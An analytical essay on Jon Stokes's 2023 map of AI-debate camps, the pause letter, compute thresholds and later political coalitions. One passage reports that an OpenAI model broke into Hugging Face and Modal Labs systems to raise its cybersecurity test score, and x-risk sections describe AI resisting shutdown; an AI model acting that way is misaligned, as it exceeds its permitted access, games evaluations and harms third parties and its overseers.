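# Jon Stokes's map of the AI debate: safety, ethics and accelerationist camps

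## Who Jon Stokes is and what prompted his map

Jon Stokes is an American technology writer and software engineer, and one of the two founders of the website Ars Technica. On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, he published *AI Safety: A Technical & Ethnographic Overview* (Stokes, 2023). In it he sorted the people arguing about AI into camps and predicted which camps would end up on the same side. The first half argues that nobody can say what makes one AI model more powerful than another, and the second describes the groups fighting about it. Stokes wrote the two together because he thought neither made sense alone.

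Jon Stokes started Ars Technica with Ken Fisher in 1998, and Condé Nast bought it ten years later. He covered processors there, sometimes under the pen name "Hannibal", and wrote a popular book on how they work, *Inside the Machine*. An author note at the bookseller Fishpond lists a degree in computer engineering from Louisiana State University, two advanced degrees in the humanities from Harvard and a doctorate then in progress at the University of Chicago. His graduate field was the history of early Christianity. According to New York Encounter's *Jon Stokes*, he is now chief product officer of Symbolic AI, which builds AI tools for publishers, so he makes part of his living from the technology whose critics he classifies. The company's January 2026 announcement, *Symbolic.ai Partners with News Corp to Deploy AI Publishing Platform*, said that Dow Jones Newswires would be the first News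 Corp newsroom to use its tools.

### Safety, ethics and acceleration in early 2023

Two communities worried about AI for years before the public did. People in AI safety work to prevent severe harm from AI, which for many of them includes human extinction. They mainly fear a system far more capable than its makers, pursuing goals that the makers specified badly and nobody can correct. People in AI ethics study harms from systems already in use, such as bias, discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Timnit Gebru, one of the field's most prominent researchers, became known for a paper showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour.

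One person can hold both worries, but the two sides competed for attention and for influence over regulators. Many ethics researchers thought that talk of extinction distracted from present victims and flattered the companies by exaggerating what their products could do. Safety advocates answered that the products were improving quickly and that the worst outcome would dwarf the harms already visible. The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the safety advocates' case more persuasive. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore* partly blamed the ethicists themselves for ridiculing ChatGPT's abilities so thoroughly that outsiders stopped listening to their sound arguments too. Stokes, however, uses "AI safety" for any worry about AI, so his essay can include an ethics critic under that heading.

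Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, formed on Twitter in 2022, largely among pseudonymous accounts. Its name plays on effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with limited resources, whose donors had paid for much of the research on AI and extinction. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. They expect technology to solve more problems than it causes, including those AI creates, and they distrust the governments and large firms that would enforce any slowdown. Stokes counted himself among them in 2023 and thought they were losing.

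### His 2021 writing on AI ethics

Stokes had come to the subject through a dispute at Google. In December 2020 Gebru, co-lead of the company's ethical AI team, left after a conflict over a paper on large language models. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper fell short of the company's bar for publication and that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met her conditions. Gebru said that Google had forced her out. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) listed the four risks in the draft: the energy and money that training consumes, text collections too large for anyone to check for abusive language, research effort diverted from models that might actually understand language, and fluent output that can fool people. The paper was published as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and "stochastic parrots" became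 the most famous phrase used by critics of language models.

That same month Stokes discussed the affair on *Episode 42* (2020) of the podcast Blocked and Reported, where the hosts had to correct him repeatedly. He described Gebru as a sociologist who did some computer science, though her doctorate came from Stanford's AI laboratory. He also offered a theory of Google's motives that relied on her being there in 2016, two years before she arrived. These are significant errors, and a reason to treat his later portraits of her and her allies with care.

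A longer treatment followed in March 2021 and circulated in a repost titled *The Fight for Ethics in AI's Lossy Compression Problem* (2021). That repost has no byline, but a second repost, *If A Representation Is "A Bid For Power" Then Google Already Rules* (2021), credits the Substack newsletter Doxa. The writer also mentions his own Blocked and Reported episode about Gebru, which identifies him as Stokes.

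His starting point was an argument from June 2020. PULSE, a program that generates a plausible sharp face from a blurred one, had turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, blamed the training data. In a tweet that The Gradient reproduced, he wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Gebru thought this far too narrow. VentureBeat quoted her as saying in a tutorial that fairness "is about society as well".

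Stokes tried to settle the matter with an idea from computing. Lossy compression makes a file smaller by discarding information. Whoever designs the method has to separate signal from noise, rank the parts of the signal by importance, and check the copy against the original on the features chosen at the start. Each step involves a value judgement. His example is the map of the 2016 American presidential election that shows each state as red or blue. At one bit per state, the fifty states take up 6.25 bytes, and the map leaves out everyone who voted for the losing side in their state. Stokes argued that maps, statues, literary canons and language models all do something similar, and that each is "a bid for power" because people use them to argue about the world.

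He read Gebru's paper in this light. On his reading, a language model learns from text in which privileged people are over-represented, and companies then release its output into the world, where it reinforces the social hierarchy that produced it. As a historian, he was reminded of the Roman Colosseum, where the seating ranked spectators by class. He thought that large, costly public representations of a social hierarchy help to perpetuate it, and that Google's language model was another example. He accepted the paper's point and credited Gebru and her allies with convincing the whole field that many models are dangerously biased. But he was irritated because he thought the ethicists had wrapped an old and simple truth in theory and jargon and built an academic discipline on it.

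Stokes's own appendix contains evidence against his position on the technical question. He goes through several papers that Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, had cited to show that bias can come from models as well as data. In one of them, researchers pruned a neural network to make it smaller, and it kept its accuracy on common features but lost accuracy on rare ones. Stokes correctly calls this lossy compression. But pruning doesn't change the training data, so the additional errors came from an engineer's decision about the model, which was Hooker's point. *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* extended the argument to a lending system built on data free of any bias.

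Stokes saw three options for the ethicists: train models on an idealised dataset, correct the models they had, or give up on large models altogether, which he labelled "Abolish AI". He thought the first was commercially impossible and the second a hard sell, and he noticed some ethicists drifting towards the third. Two years later he included that drift in his forecast.

### The case against the pause letter

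In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Stokes had spent some weeks on a draft about the tribes of AI safety. He scrapped it and rebuilt the piece around the letter because he thought the quoted phrase contained the whole problem.

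Stokes observed that people who want to ban assault weapons can at least point to one, whereas nobody has ever seen the superhuman machine that the letter was meant to prevent. That leaves GPT-4 as the standard for judging what counts as "more powerful". Stokes turned to an interview that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given to the podcaster Lex Fridman. For years people had judged language models by their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's number secret, and by Stokes's account Altman said it was no longer a straightforward guide to ability. The improvement over GPT-3 came from many small gains in the choice of data, training, fine-tuning and the way the finished model runs, which added up to a large one. OpenAI was still finding out how large, and had opened its evaluation tools so that the public could help.

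*AI Safety* bases several objections on this. A cap on parameters or chips would miss every gain that comes from somewhere else, and it would push researchers to look for those gains. If a single country stayed outside the cap, laboratories there could combine the new tricks with unlimited scale and produce the sudden leap that the signatories feared. Regulators could try to stop the small improvements too, but only through massively invasive supervision of ordinary research.

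Stokes also did not think that telling the laboratories to study their models instead of strengthening them would solve the problem. Explaining and measuring a model is a large part of how engineers improve it, so allowing that research would also allow them to make models stronger. He compared the letter to a demand that manufacturers stop building faster cars until somebody works out what speed is. He thought the letter's demand made sense only as a call to halt all AI development, which the letter did not ask for.

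### Thresholds, speedometers and what survives

Stokes came across the first difficulty for this argument about twenty minutes after he published it. He reread OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and found that the company had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power. He added the passage as the solution to a puzzle in Altman's remarks, but it also weakens his main claim. If a laboratory can forecast test scores before a large training run, a pause can apply to any run whose forecast beats GPT-4's scores. As Stokes noted, the method works only for abilities that have a test, but it is still useful for setting such a limit.

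Lawmakers later used a measure Stokes had ruled out, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same figure in a 2025 law. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The letter's demand could therefore have been written as a numerical limit on computation, and a laboratory knows before training starts how much it will use. The letter also called for the tracking of "large pools of computational capability", a passage that Stokes quotes but does not discuss.

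A clear computation threshold can still miss capable models, though. Training computation is usually estimated as six times the active parameters times the units of text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion units of text, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4 and well under the European threshold, yet DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, the kind of result Stokes predicted. The European law allows for such cases by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold on other grounds. The duties the threshold triggers are to assess and report, and a ban based on the same threshold would be much harder to justify.

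The leak matters more the longer the pause lasts. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, better methods would have had the same effect over a six-month pause as about 1.7 times as much computation (2 to the power 6/8). Over three years, with the cap unchanged, the effect would have been the same as more than twenty times as much. The letter asked for six months, so Stokes's objection to it is weak, though the same objection would be strong against any permanent limit that nobody updates.

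In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, began to rate them by the length of the software tasks they can finish half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-4 came out at about five minutes and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about fifty. In December 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but with a margin of error running from under two hours to over twenty, because it had too few long tasks to test it on. The scale separates one generation of models from the next quite easily but is imprecise at the frontier, where a regulator would most want precision. Stokes was right that the letter's signatories had no agreed measure of power in March 2023, two years before METR's scale, but wrong that this left a total halt as the only coherent request. A rule can use a rough proxy, as rules about engine size do, and tolerate some evasion.

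One of his supporting guesses now looks wrong. He wrote in a postscript that GPT-4 was probably smaller than GPT-3, which would have shown that OpenAI could make progress without building larger models. A few months later, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly ten times GPT-3's 175 billion. OpenAI has never confirmed the figure.

### Why the tribes needed a technical argument

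Stokes calls AI safety a "scissor", an issue that splits a group into strong supporters and strong opponents. Most such issues concern something both sides have seen, but here each side has to imagine the thing before deciding whether it is friend or foe. In a mock conversation he uses as an example, a worried person has seen a chatbot give instructions for robbing a bank and imagines the next one giving instructions for a nuclear bomb, while Stokes has seen some very funny AI-made pictures of Snoop Dogg and imagines a force for good. They are judging different things, and neither can correct the other because there is no agreed measure of what the models can do. Without one, he thought, people fall back on asking who else is on their side.

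That answer was unusually hard to work out in 2023. Stokes says newcomers arrive with their existing political loyalties, look for the correct side, and find that the old political divisions do not fit. Some then rearrange their friendships around AI, while others keep to the old divisions. On the day of the letter, Stokes, a self-described opponent of "woke" politics, found himself cheering on a far-left account that feared a technocratic regime of AI control. Effective altruists and accelerationists were so alike in manners and background that he could not have told them apart at a party without asking about AI.

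Stokes also claimed that Bender and Gebru regarded measuring intelligence as a racist project. In his view, anyone who believes that has little to contribute to a discussion of how much more intelligent GPT-4 is than GPT-3.

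## The camps and how people are sorted into them

In *AI Safety*, Stokes says newcomers first look for the "correct" side, then choose between new allies and old ones. They do the first while still learning what the argument is about, and the usual signals mislead them. A New York magazine profile of Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, described Sam Altman as an effective altruist, but by Stokes's account the movement saw him as its chief villain. On the day of the pause letter, Stokes watched Geoffrey Miller, a "gender critical" evolutionary psychologist, side with Gary Marcus, whom Stokes calls a "woke AI ethicist".

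The camps differ in how far they have moved from the old divisions to new alliances. The people Stokes calls Boomers have not got past the first step. Those he calls Intelligence Deniers know the subject well enough to see that the old divisions do not fit, but they will not give them up, which he describes as choosing to "tweet through it". Accelerationists and most of the letter's supporters have regrouped. Stokes says little about why some people regroup and others refuse, except that the Deniers' politics rule out some of the available allies. He also mentions the rationalists, a community founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and devoted to better reasoning.

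### Judging something nobody has seen

Stokes called AI safety "a weird sort of scissor" because people are judging something imaginary, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do any mental work a person can. In a mock conversation, he asks a worried person why, if we are only imagining godlike machines, we should imagine Dionysus and not Apollo. He also proposed "Stokes's Law", under which every online discussion of AI safety eventually reaches a comparison with nuclear weapons. He thought the comparison persuaded only people who already agreed, and he had some sympathy for those who laughed at safety advocates as boys telling ghost stories round a campfire.

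This account fits the dispute between x-riskers and accelerationists much better than it fits the rest of his map. Most of the people he classifies fear something that already exists. Anyone can inspect a biased hiring program or an unreliable model attached to hospital software, and Stokes's own fear of accidents concerned models that companies were selling in 2023. Those arguments are about how often the harm occurs and who should be held responsible, and evidence can settle at least some of these questions.

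X-riskers have a reason for picturing AI as a foe. As Ozy Brennan explains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, they think people may build an extraordinarily powerful AI before they know how to make it do what they want, and that a system with the wrong goals would resist attempts to switch it off. One can reject that argument, but the Apollo reply doesn't answer it.

### The camps one by one

Stokes uses "AI Safetyists" for everyone with any kind of worry about AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends much the same usage, in which safety work covers every effort to prevent harms from AI, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, though many researchers would have found Stokes's usage too broad in 2023. Stokes divides the Safetyists into three groups.

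The language police worry that language models will produce offensive text, spread disinformation, or help with phishing and other manipulation on a large scale. Stokes places Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, in this camp, along with most of the campaigners on disinformation and diversity who comment on AI without working on it.

Chernobylists fear what will happen when somebody connects a model nobody fully understands to a real system, especially a critical or armed one. Stokes puts himself in this camp, along with David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher. Stokes has in mind both a single spectacular accident, as the name suggests, and a slow one that hardly anyone notices, such as a medical chatbot that gets certain drug interactions wrong. He says Chernobylists consider offensive language trivial and talk of extinction "sci-fi nonsense".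 Members of the camp disagree about the remedy. Chapman wants to slow development, while Stokes wants to keep building and use AI against the disorder it creates.

Stokes first defined X-riskers as people who are "absolutely convinced" that humanity is doomed once an AGI appears, but he softened the definition the same day. He gives Yudkowsky as his example and includes many other rationalists and effective altruists. Even Yudkowsky's view is conditional. As Brennan reports it, nobody could use our current understanding of AI to build an AGI that spares humanity. Yudkowsky therefore wants an indefinite pause, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, noted Yudkowsky's complaint in Time that the letter did not go nearly far enough. Other people who take the danger seriously are much less certain. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*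 (2026), leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher.

Boomers fit AI into existing left-right quarrels. Stokes names no members of this camp. Blue-tribe Boomers, on the left, dislike AI because capitalists make it, because it threatens the sales of artists and short-story writers, and because it looks to them like a right-wing tool for controlling the masses. Red-tribe Boomers see AI as a product of "woke" technology companies, object to the amount of AI-made pornography, and suspect that a machine that is neither human nor angelic must be demonic. Both tribes distrust Altman, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and object to their longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

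Stokes portrays Intelligence Deniers as people who think IQ is a racist fiction and therefore reject any talk of machines becoming more intelligent. They regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for statistics. They dismiss technical fixes because they think only a complete reform of society will do, and they want white male allies such as Marcus to keep quiet. He names Bender and Timnit Gebru among the clique's members.

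People in the field more often speak of safety, ethics and accelerationist camps. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a safety researcher jokes that ethicists mistake safety people for accelerationists, accelerationists mistake them for ethicists, and safety people want to be friends with both. Stokes's camps only roughly match these three.

| Stokes's camp | Named examples | Main fear or complaint | Nearest group in the trio |
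|---|---|---|---|
| Language police | Gary Marcus | Offensive output, disinformation, manipulation | Ethics |
| Chernobylists | David Chapman, Jon Stokes | Accidents in critical systems | Safety for Chapman, accelerationists for Stokes |
| X-riskers | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Human extinction | Safety |
| Blue-tribe Boomers | None | Capitalist control, artists' lost income | Partly ethics |
| Red-tribe Boomers | None | "Woke" corporate power, sexual immorality | None |
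| Intelligence Deniers | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru | Hype, exploitation, racism | Ethics |

Stokes sorts the camps by different criteria. He separates the Safetyists by what they fear, and the Boomers by how they reason, since a Boomer is anyone still stuck at the first step, whatever the worry. The Deniers share a belief about IQ, but much of his description concerns whom they dislike, including Marcus, Altman and "techbros" in general. The language police and the blue-tribe Boomers hold heavily overlapping opinions, but differ in employment, since the language police have paid posts in the media and universities. A lecturer who distrusts IQ tests, fears disinformation and blames capitalism for the plight of illustrators could therefore belong to three camps.

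A rival map by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) sorts people by the words they use. For example, people in one faction talk about safety, and those in another talk about ethics or integrity. That test is easier to apply, but it would put Stokes, who says "safety" for everything, among people he thinks are badly wrong.

### One wrong answer about drugs

Stokes's medical example can show how the camps would interpret a single event. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, that they can safely take ibuprofen. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and several patients end up in intensive care before a pharmacist spots the error.

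This is already the kind of disaster a Chernobylist fears. The hospital used the model on patients before anyone knew where it failed, and other hospitals may be using the same model without noticing the problem, because each case of bleeding looks like bad luck. Chapman would presumably want fewer such systems, and Stokes would presumably want a second model to check the first. An accelerationist who worries less about accidents would ask how often tired doctors make the same mistake.

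An x-risker would see this as a small tragedy but a serious warning. They would argue that the hospital can turn this chatbot off, but that makers who cannot control a simple system should not build one that might resist being turned off. A blue-tribe Boomer would suspect that the hospital had replaced its staff to save money, and a red-tribe Boomer would resent what they saw as a woke technology company posing as the family doctor. The language police, as Stokes defines them, would have little to add because the advice is not offensive and nobody meant to deceive. At most, they could call it misinformation.

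In Stokes's portrait, an Intelligence Denier would reply that the machine had no intelligence to begin with, and would blame capitalism. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more useful answer. It draws on a classification of failures by Deborah Raji and colleagues. The task may have been impossible from the start, the engineers may have made mistakes, or the system may have broken down in ordinary use. All of these are more dangerous when sellers overstate what the system can do. Bender also discusses the "moral crumple zone", in which the worker closest to an accident, here perhaps the pharmacist, takes the blame and so protects the company. A hospital inquiry could start from these points without settling whether the chatbot was intelligent.

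Stokes wrote that the Deniers take concerns about AI seriously only if they involve language. But when Gebru guest-hosted a podcast for her research institute, DAIR, in April 2024, the episode's "Fresh AI Hell" list included something very close to Stokes's own example, a tool called DrugGPT meant to help doctors in England prescribe medicines.

### What Bender and Gebru say themselves

Stokes identified a real belief. Bender calls human intelligence "an ill-defined concept, based on race science", and she rejects the idea that one number can represent a person's mental abilities. She can hold this view and still contribute to the measurement of machines. In the same article she asks developers to test AI systems rigorously, even "severely", before anyone uses them. She objects to treating scores on a few tests as proof of a general ability to reason. A hospital can measure how often a chatbot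 is right about warfarin without a theory of intelligence, and Bender wants more testing of that kind.

Bender's low opinion of what the models can do is harder to defend. She calls AI a "parlor trick" because, in her view, language models only manipulate the form of language, and readers supply the meaning by imagining a mind behind the text. This accounts well for ELIZA, a simple chatbot of 1966 to which people confided private matters. It is a poor explanation of the models' progress on METR's scale, where the length of the software tasks they could complete rose from minutes to hours between 2023 and 2025, since text that fools a reader still can't make a broken program run. In May 2026 Bender was still dismissing the companies' warnings about their own products as "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty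 Associate says* (2026).

However, much of her case would still hold if the machines were brilliant rather than a parlor trick. She describes the badly paid workers who label data and rate answers, the officials who use a program's output to avoid responsibility, and the power that collects in companies with enough data and computers. That last problem would become more serious if the machines were brilliant.

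On 31 March 2023, the day after Stokes's essay, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper answered the pause letter, which had cited their work. As quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. These are ordinary regulatory demands, and a watermark is the kind of technical fix that Stokes thought the clique forbade. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, shared his main objection to the letter, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

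Stokes's claim that they were hostile to possible allies has better support. In the longer extract that Axbom (2023) posted, the four describe the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation that looks forward to "radically enhanced posthumans" and trillions of digital people. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed its letter.

### The argument about eugenics

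Stokes accused Gebru of "conspiracy theories" about the pursuit of AGI as a eugenics project. A year later, she and the philosopher Émile Torres published the argument in full. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, because the people they were describing kept moving from one movement to another. On the DAIR podcast, Gebru recalled that AGI had been giving her "eugenics vibes" and that she wanted to write about it with Torres, who had once belonged to these circles.

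The argument begins with two waves of eugenics, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first tried to improve humanity through selective breeding, and the second looked to genetic technology. Gebru regards transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings or replace them with something better, as direct descendants of the eugenicists. She links the later movements through the people they share, such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who were both on the extropians' mailing list. She and Torres find two old habits in the pursuit of AGI: ranking minds by intelligence and being ready to discount people alive now against vast future populations. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, which uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

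Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that their successors may spread across the stars. An outsider needs to know that to follow their argument. But an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Brennan also thinks the disagreement over priorities is mainly factual, since a person who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will put it ahead of climate change without needing an exotic moral theory. That is a good answer to the charge of neglecting the living. However, Brennan responds mostly to Torres and does not discuss the history of eugenics.

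Gebru and Torres's charge has some historical basis. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But an idea's origins are weak evidence about the people who hold it now. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were both eugenicists, and using their methods in drug trials does not commit researchers to their politics. To support the charge, Gebru and Torres need to show that the prejudice influences particular decisions. Even so, their argument is about intellectual influence and alleges no secret plan, so "conspiracy theory" is the wrong name for it.

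### Whether Marcus fits his label

Marcus fits his camp worse than anyone else Stokes names. *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, which Marcus published just before the pause letter became public, gave his immediate fear as "mediocre AI", unreliable software that companies deploy widely anyway. He thought access mattered more than intelligence, since one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. His example was Adept, a company that had raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software. This is the Chernobylists' fear, and Marcus had published it before Stokes classified him.

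The label partly fits, because Marcus also worried about disinformation and phishing, and cited a Europol report on both. That essay does not discuss offensive language. In June 2023 he told an interviewer that he was not "that concerned" about human extinction for the time being (Taipei Times, 2023). He had signed the pause letter, but CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) notes that he did not sign the May statement on extinction that Altman and others supported.

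Two years later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus raised his estimate of the chance of doom to about 3%. He had watched Elon Musk's company fail to control its chatbot, Grok, and he feared that language models might end up commanding drones or even nuclear weapons. He quoted with approval Yudkowsky's remark that the AI industry was decades from the level of safety in Chernobyl's control room on the night of the explosion. Marcus, Stokes's leading example of the language police, was repeating the Chernobylists' comparison as made by Yudkowsky, the best-known x-risker.

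Marcus signed the letter because he agreed with its spirit, though on the day it appeared he asked, as Stokes did, what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant and how anyone would know. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he wrote that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones. A language-model researcher whom Murray interviewed for the University of California shared Marcus's fear of models that seem clever enough for critical work but are too unreliable to do it. That researcher did not sign, mainly because he thought the letter paid too little attention to such concrete dangers.

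## The alliances he saw and the two sides he predicted

Marcus and Yudkowsky came from camps that Stokes called "longstanding culture war enemies" in *AI Safety*. The language police found it ridiculous to fear an AI that kills everyone with nanobots, while the x-riskers felt the same about fearing a chatbot coaxed into printing a racial stereotype. But in spring 2023 both wanted governments to regulate AI or slow it down. Stokes thought the truce was temporary because neither camp was interested in the other's reasons.

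Effective altruists and accelerationists had almost everything in common except their opinion of AI, but that difference was enough to make them hostile. Stokes recalled an accelerationist audio chat on Twitter that opened with the question of why the x-riskers had not killed any AI researchers yet, and when they would start. He added that Yudkowsky was now "calling for airstrikes on datacenters". This leaves out that Yudkowsky wanted governments to ban large training runs by international agreement and enforce the ban with force if necessary, and was not asking private citizens to attack anyone.

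The Intelligence Deniers had hardly any allies. Stokes said they could join a conversation about offensive language but had to leave when it turned to dangerous capabilities. Bender quarrelled with both Marcus and the companies, and Stokes joked that she and LeCun agreed on nothing about AI except that Marcus should shut up. Both tribes of Boomers despised longtermists, so the effective altruists had enemies on the left and the right.

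### A Chernobylist who wanted to go faster

Stokes has a Chernobylist's fears but favors an accelerationist remedy, using more AI to contain the damage. Chapman shares the fears but would slow development. Stokes called their disagreement "a debate for another day," although his forecast puts them on opposite sides. They seem to have stayed on good terms, as Stokes was still recommending Chapman's newsletter to his readers in September 2025.

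One commenter on the essay thought the Chernobylists were obviously right to expect accidents but could not see why that ruled out the x-riskers' worry. The commenter argued that extinction would be at least a million times worse than Chernobyl, so it deserved attention unless somebody could plainly dismiss it. Stokes's description of the worry as "sci-fi nonsense" was a dismissal without an argument.

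Something close to Stokes's fear came true in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described Altman as "a leading proponent of AI acceleration", but reported that the breach had led OpenAI to pause its training. Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". Stokes's remedy also received a little support. The AI Daily Brief quoted an X user who credited another developer's model, GLM 5.2, with saving Hugging Face.

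The original Chernobyl accident also helped opponents of nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a referendum the following year. If Stokes is right about the danger, an accident will probably win more support for Chapman's remedy than for Stokes's own.

### The forecast

Stokes took the name "Butlerian" from Frank Herbert's *Dune*, where humanity once fought a crusade against every machine that does the work of a mind, down to pocket calculators. He predicted that "most of the camps and subgroups" he had described would converge on a real-life version of this crusade. The Intelligence Deniers were already Butlerians. The Boomers and most of the AI Safetyists would join them, either because they had metaphysical objections of their own or because it was convenient, since they shared the goal of slowing or stopping AI. Everyone else would become an effective accelerationist. Stokes told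 readers who doubted this two-way split that they were wrong, and he thought his own side was increasingly outnumbered.

He also expected the Intelligence Deniers to shrink. Their infighting would drive their allies into the language police camp, and each advance in the models would make it harder to insist that there was no real innovation.

Stokes gave no dates for his predictions, but some outcomes would still count against them. The first fails if the camps dislike AI for different reasons and keep backing different measures. The second fails if a lasting group with money or influence wants neither a halt nor full speed. The third fails if the Deniers' criticisms gain followers while the models improve.

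Stokes uses "Butlerian" for anyone who wants AI slowed or stopped, though the crusade in *Dune* was for abolition. Altman sounded like a Butlerian in Stokes's sense in July 2026, but very few people in the debate have ever wanted AI abolished.

### The coalition against AI

Part of the coalition did form. Michel Justen, who works at a centre for AI journalism funded by a major donor to AI safety, describes it in *A guide to the AI tribes*. In July 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, and his allies tried to pass a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI. The broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. This "horseshoe coalition", as Justen calls it, held together in November, when Sacks's side tried to put similar language into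 the annual defence bill.

The vote is weaker evidence for Stokes's prediction than the margin suggests. The senators were deciding who may regulate AI, and a senator can leave regulation to the states without wanting to slow AI development.

Hostility on the right went further at the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, which drew about 1,200 people, including several senators and members of the administration. Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist whom Stokes had seen siding with Marcus over the pause letter, called superintelligence "a false god" and urged his audience to treat its developers as traitors and apostates. The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025) reports that later that day he told an executive of the defence software company Palantir that the AI industry shares "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".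 Nearly every speaker distrusted the industry, and one suggested an alliance with labour unions. This hostility resembles that of Stokes's red-tribe Boomers, who suspect that AI is demonic.

But Miller was not a typical delegate. He had warned about extinction for years and came to the conference to recruit conservatives. He is an agnostic, and he told fellow safety advocates afterwards that he had no objection to modest genetic selection. In his speech he praised an AI dating service he advises, which matches people who want to marry and have children, and he distinguished such narrow tools from the superintelligence he wanted to ban worldwide. The crusaders in *Dune* would not have made that distinction. Some of the other speakers thought AI could do good if society controlled it, and a conservative chatbot would satisfy those who mainly objected to "woke" ones.

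The x-riskers have started looking for allies on the left as well. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares met Sanders in February 2026, after years in which their community had treated public persuasion as a distraction. Some people in AI safety think this is a mistake. The commentator Anton Leicht expects a popular movement to campaign for child safety laws and bans on data centres, and to drop the issue of extinction. He has some support from a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI. But organisers conclude from the same poll that a cause with so little appeal needs partners to get into a bill at all.

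An attack on Altman's house in April 2026 showed how divided the potential partners still were. Police arrested a twenty-year-old man who had reportedly posted as "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI and people in AI safety generally condemned the attack, while many Reddit and Instagram users cheered it. Dislike of AI is common, but few people join a movement to stop it. A national poll found that voters had a worse opinion of AI than of the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, yet Transformer counted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people at a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026.

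Two researchers looked for common ground between Bluesky, a social network that leans left, and Truth Social, one that leans right. They used GPT-5 to extract about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each, grouped the claims by topic, and kept 30 topics that both sides discussed. The model listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement. The researchers found hardly any posts on Bluesky that welcomed AI without reservation, while opinion on Truth Social was much more mixed. They regarded the work as exploratory, and the data from Truth Social were thin. Still, the many AI enthusiasts on a right-wing network are some evidence that the conference speakers were more opposed to AI than their voters were.

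Stokes's first prediction has come half true so far. Left and right have cooperated against the industry on particular bills, usually out of convenience, as he described, but the camps have kept their separate goals. Safety advocates have not come to dislike technology either. Justen says the typical one still "loves a good Waymo ride" in a driverless taxi.

### Did the Intelligence Deniers shrink?

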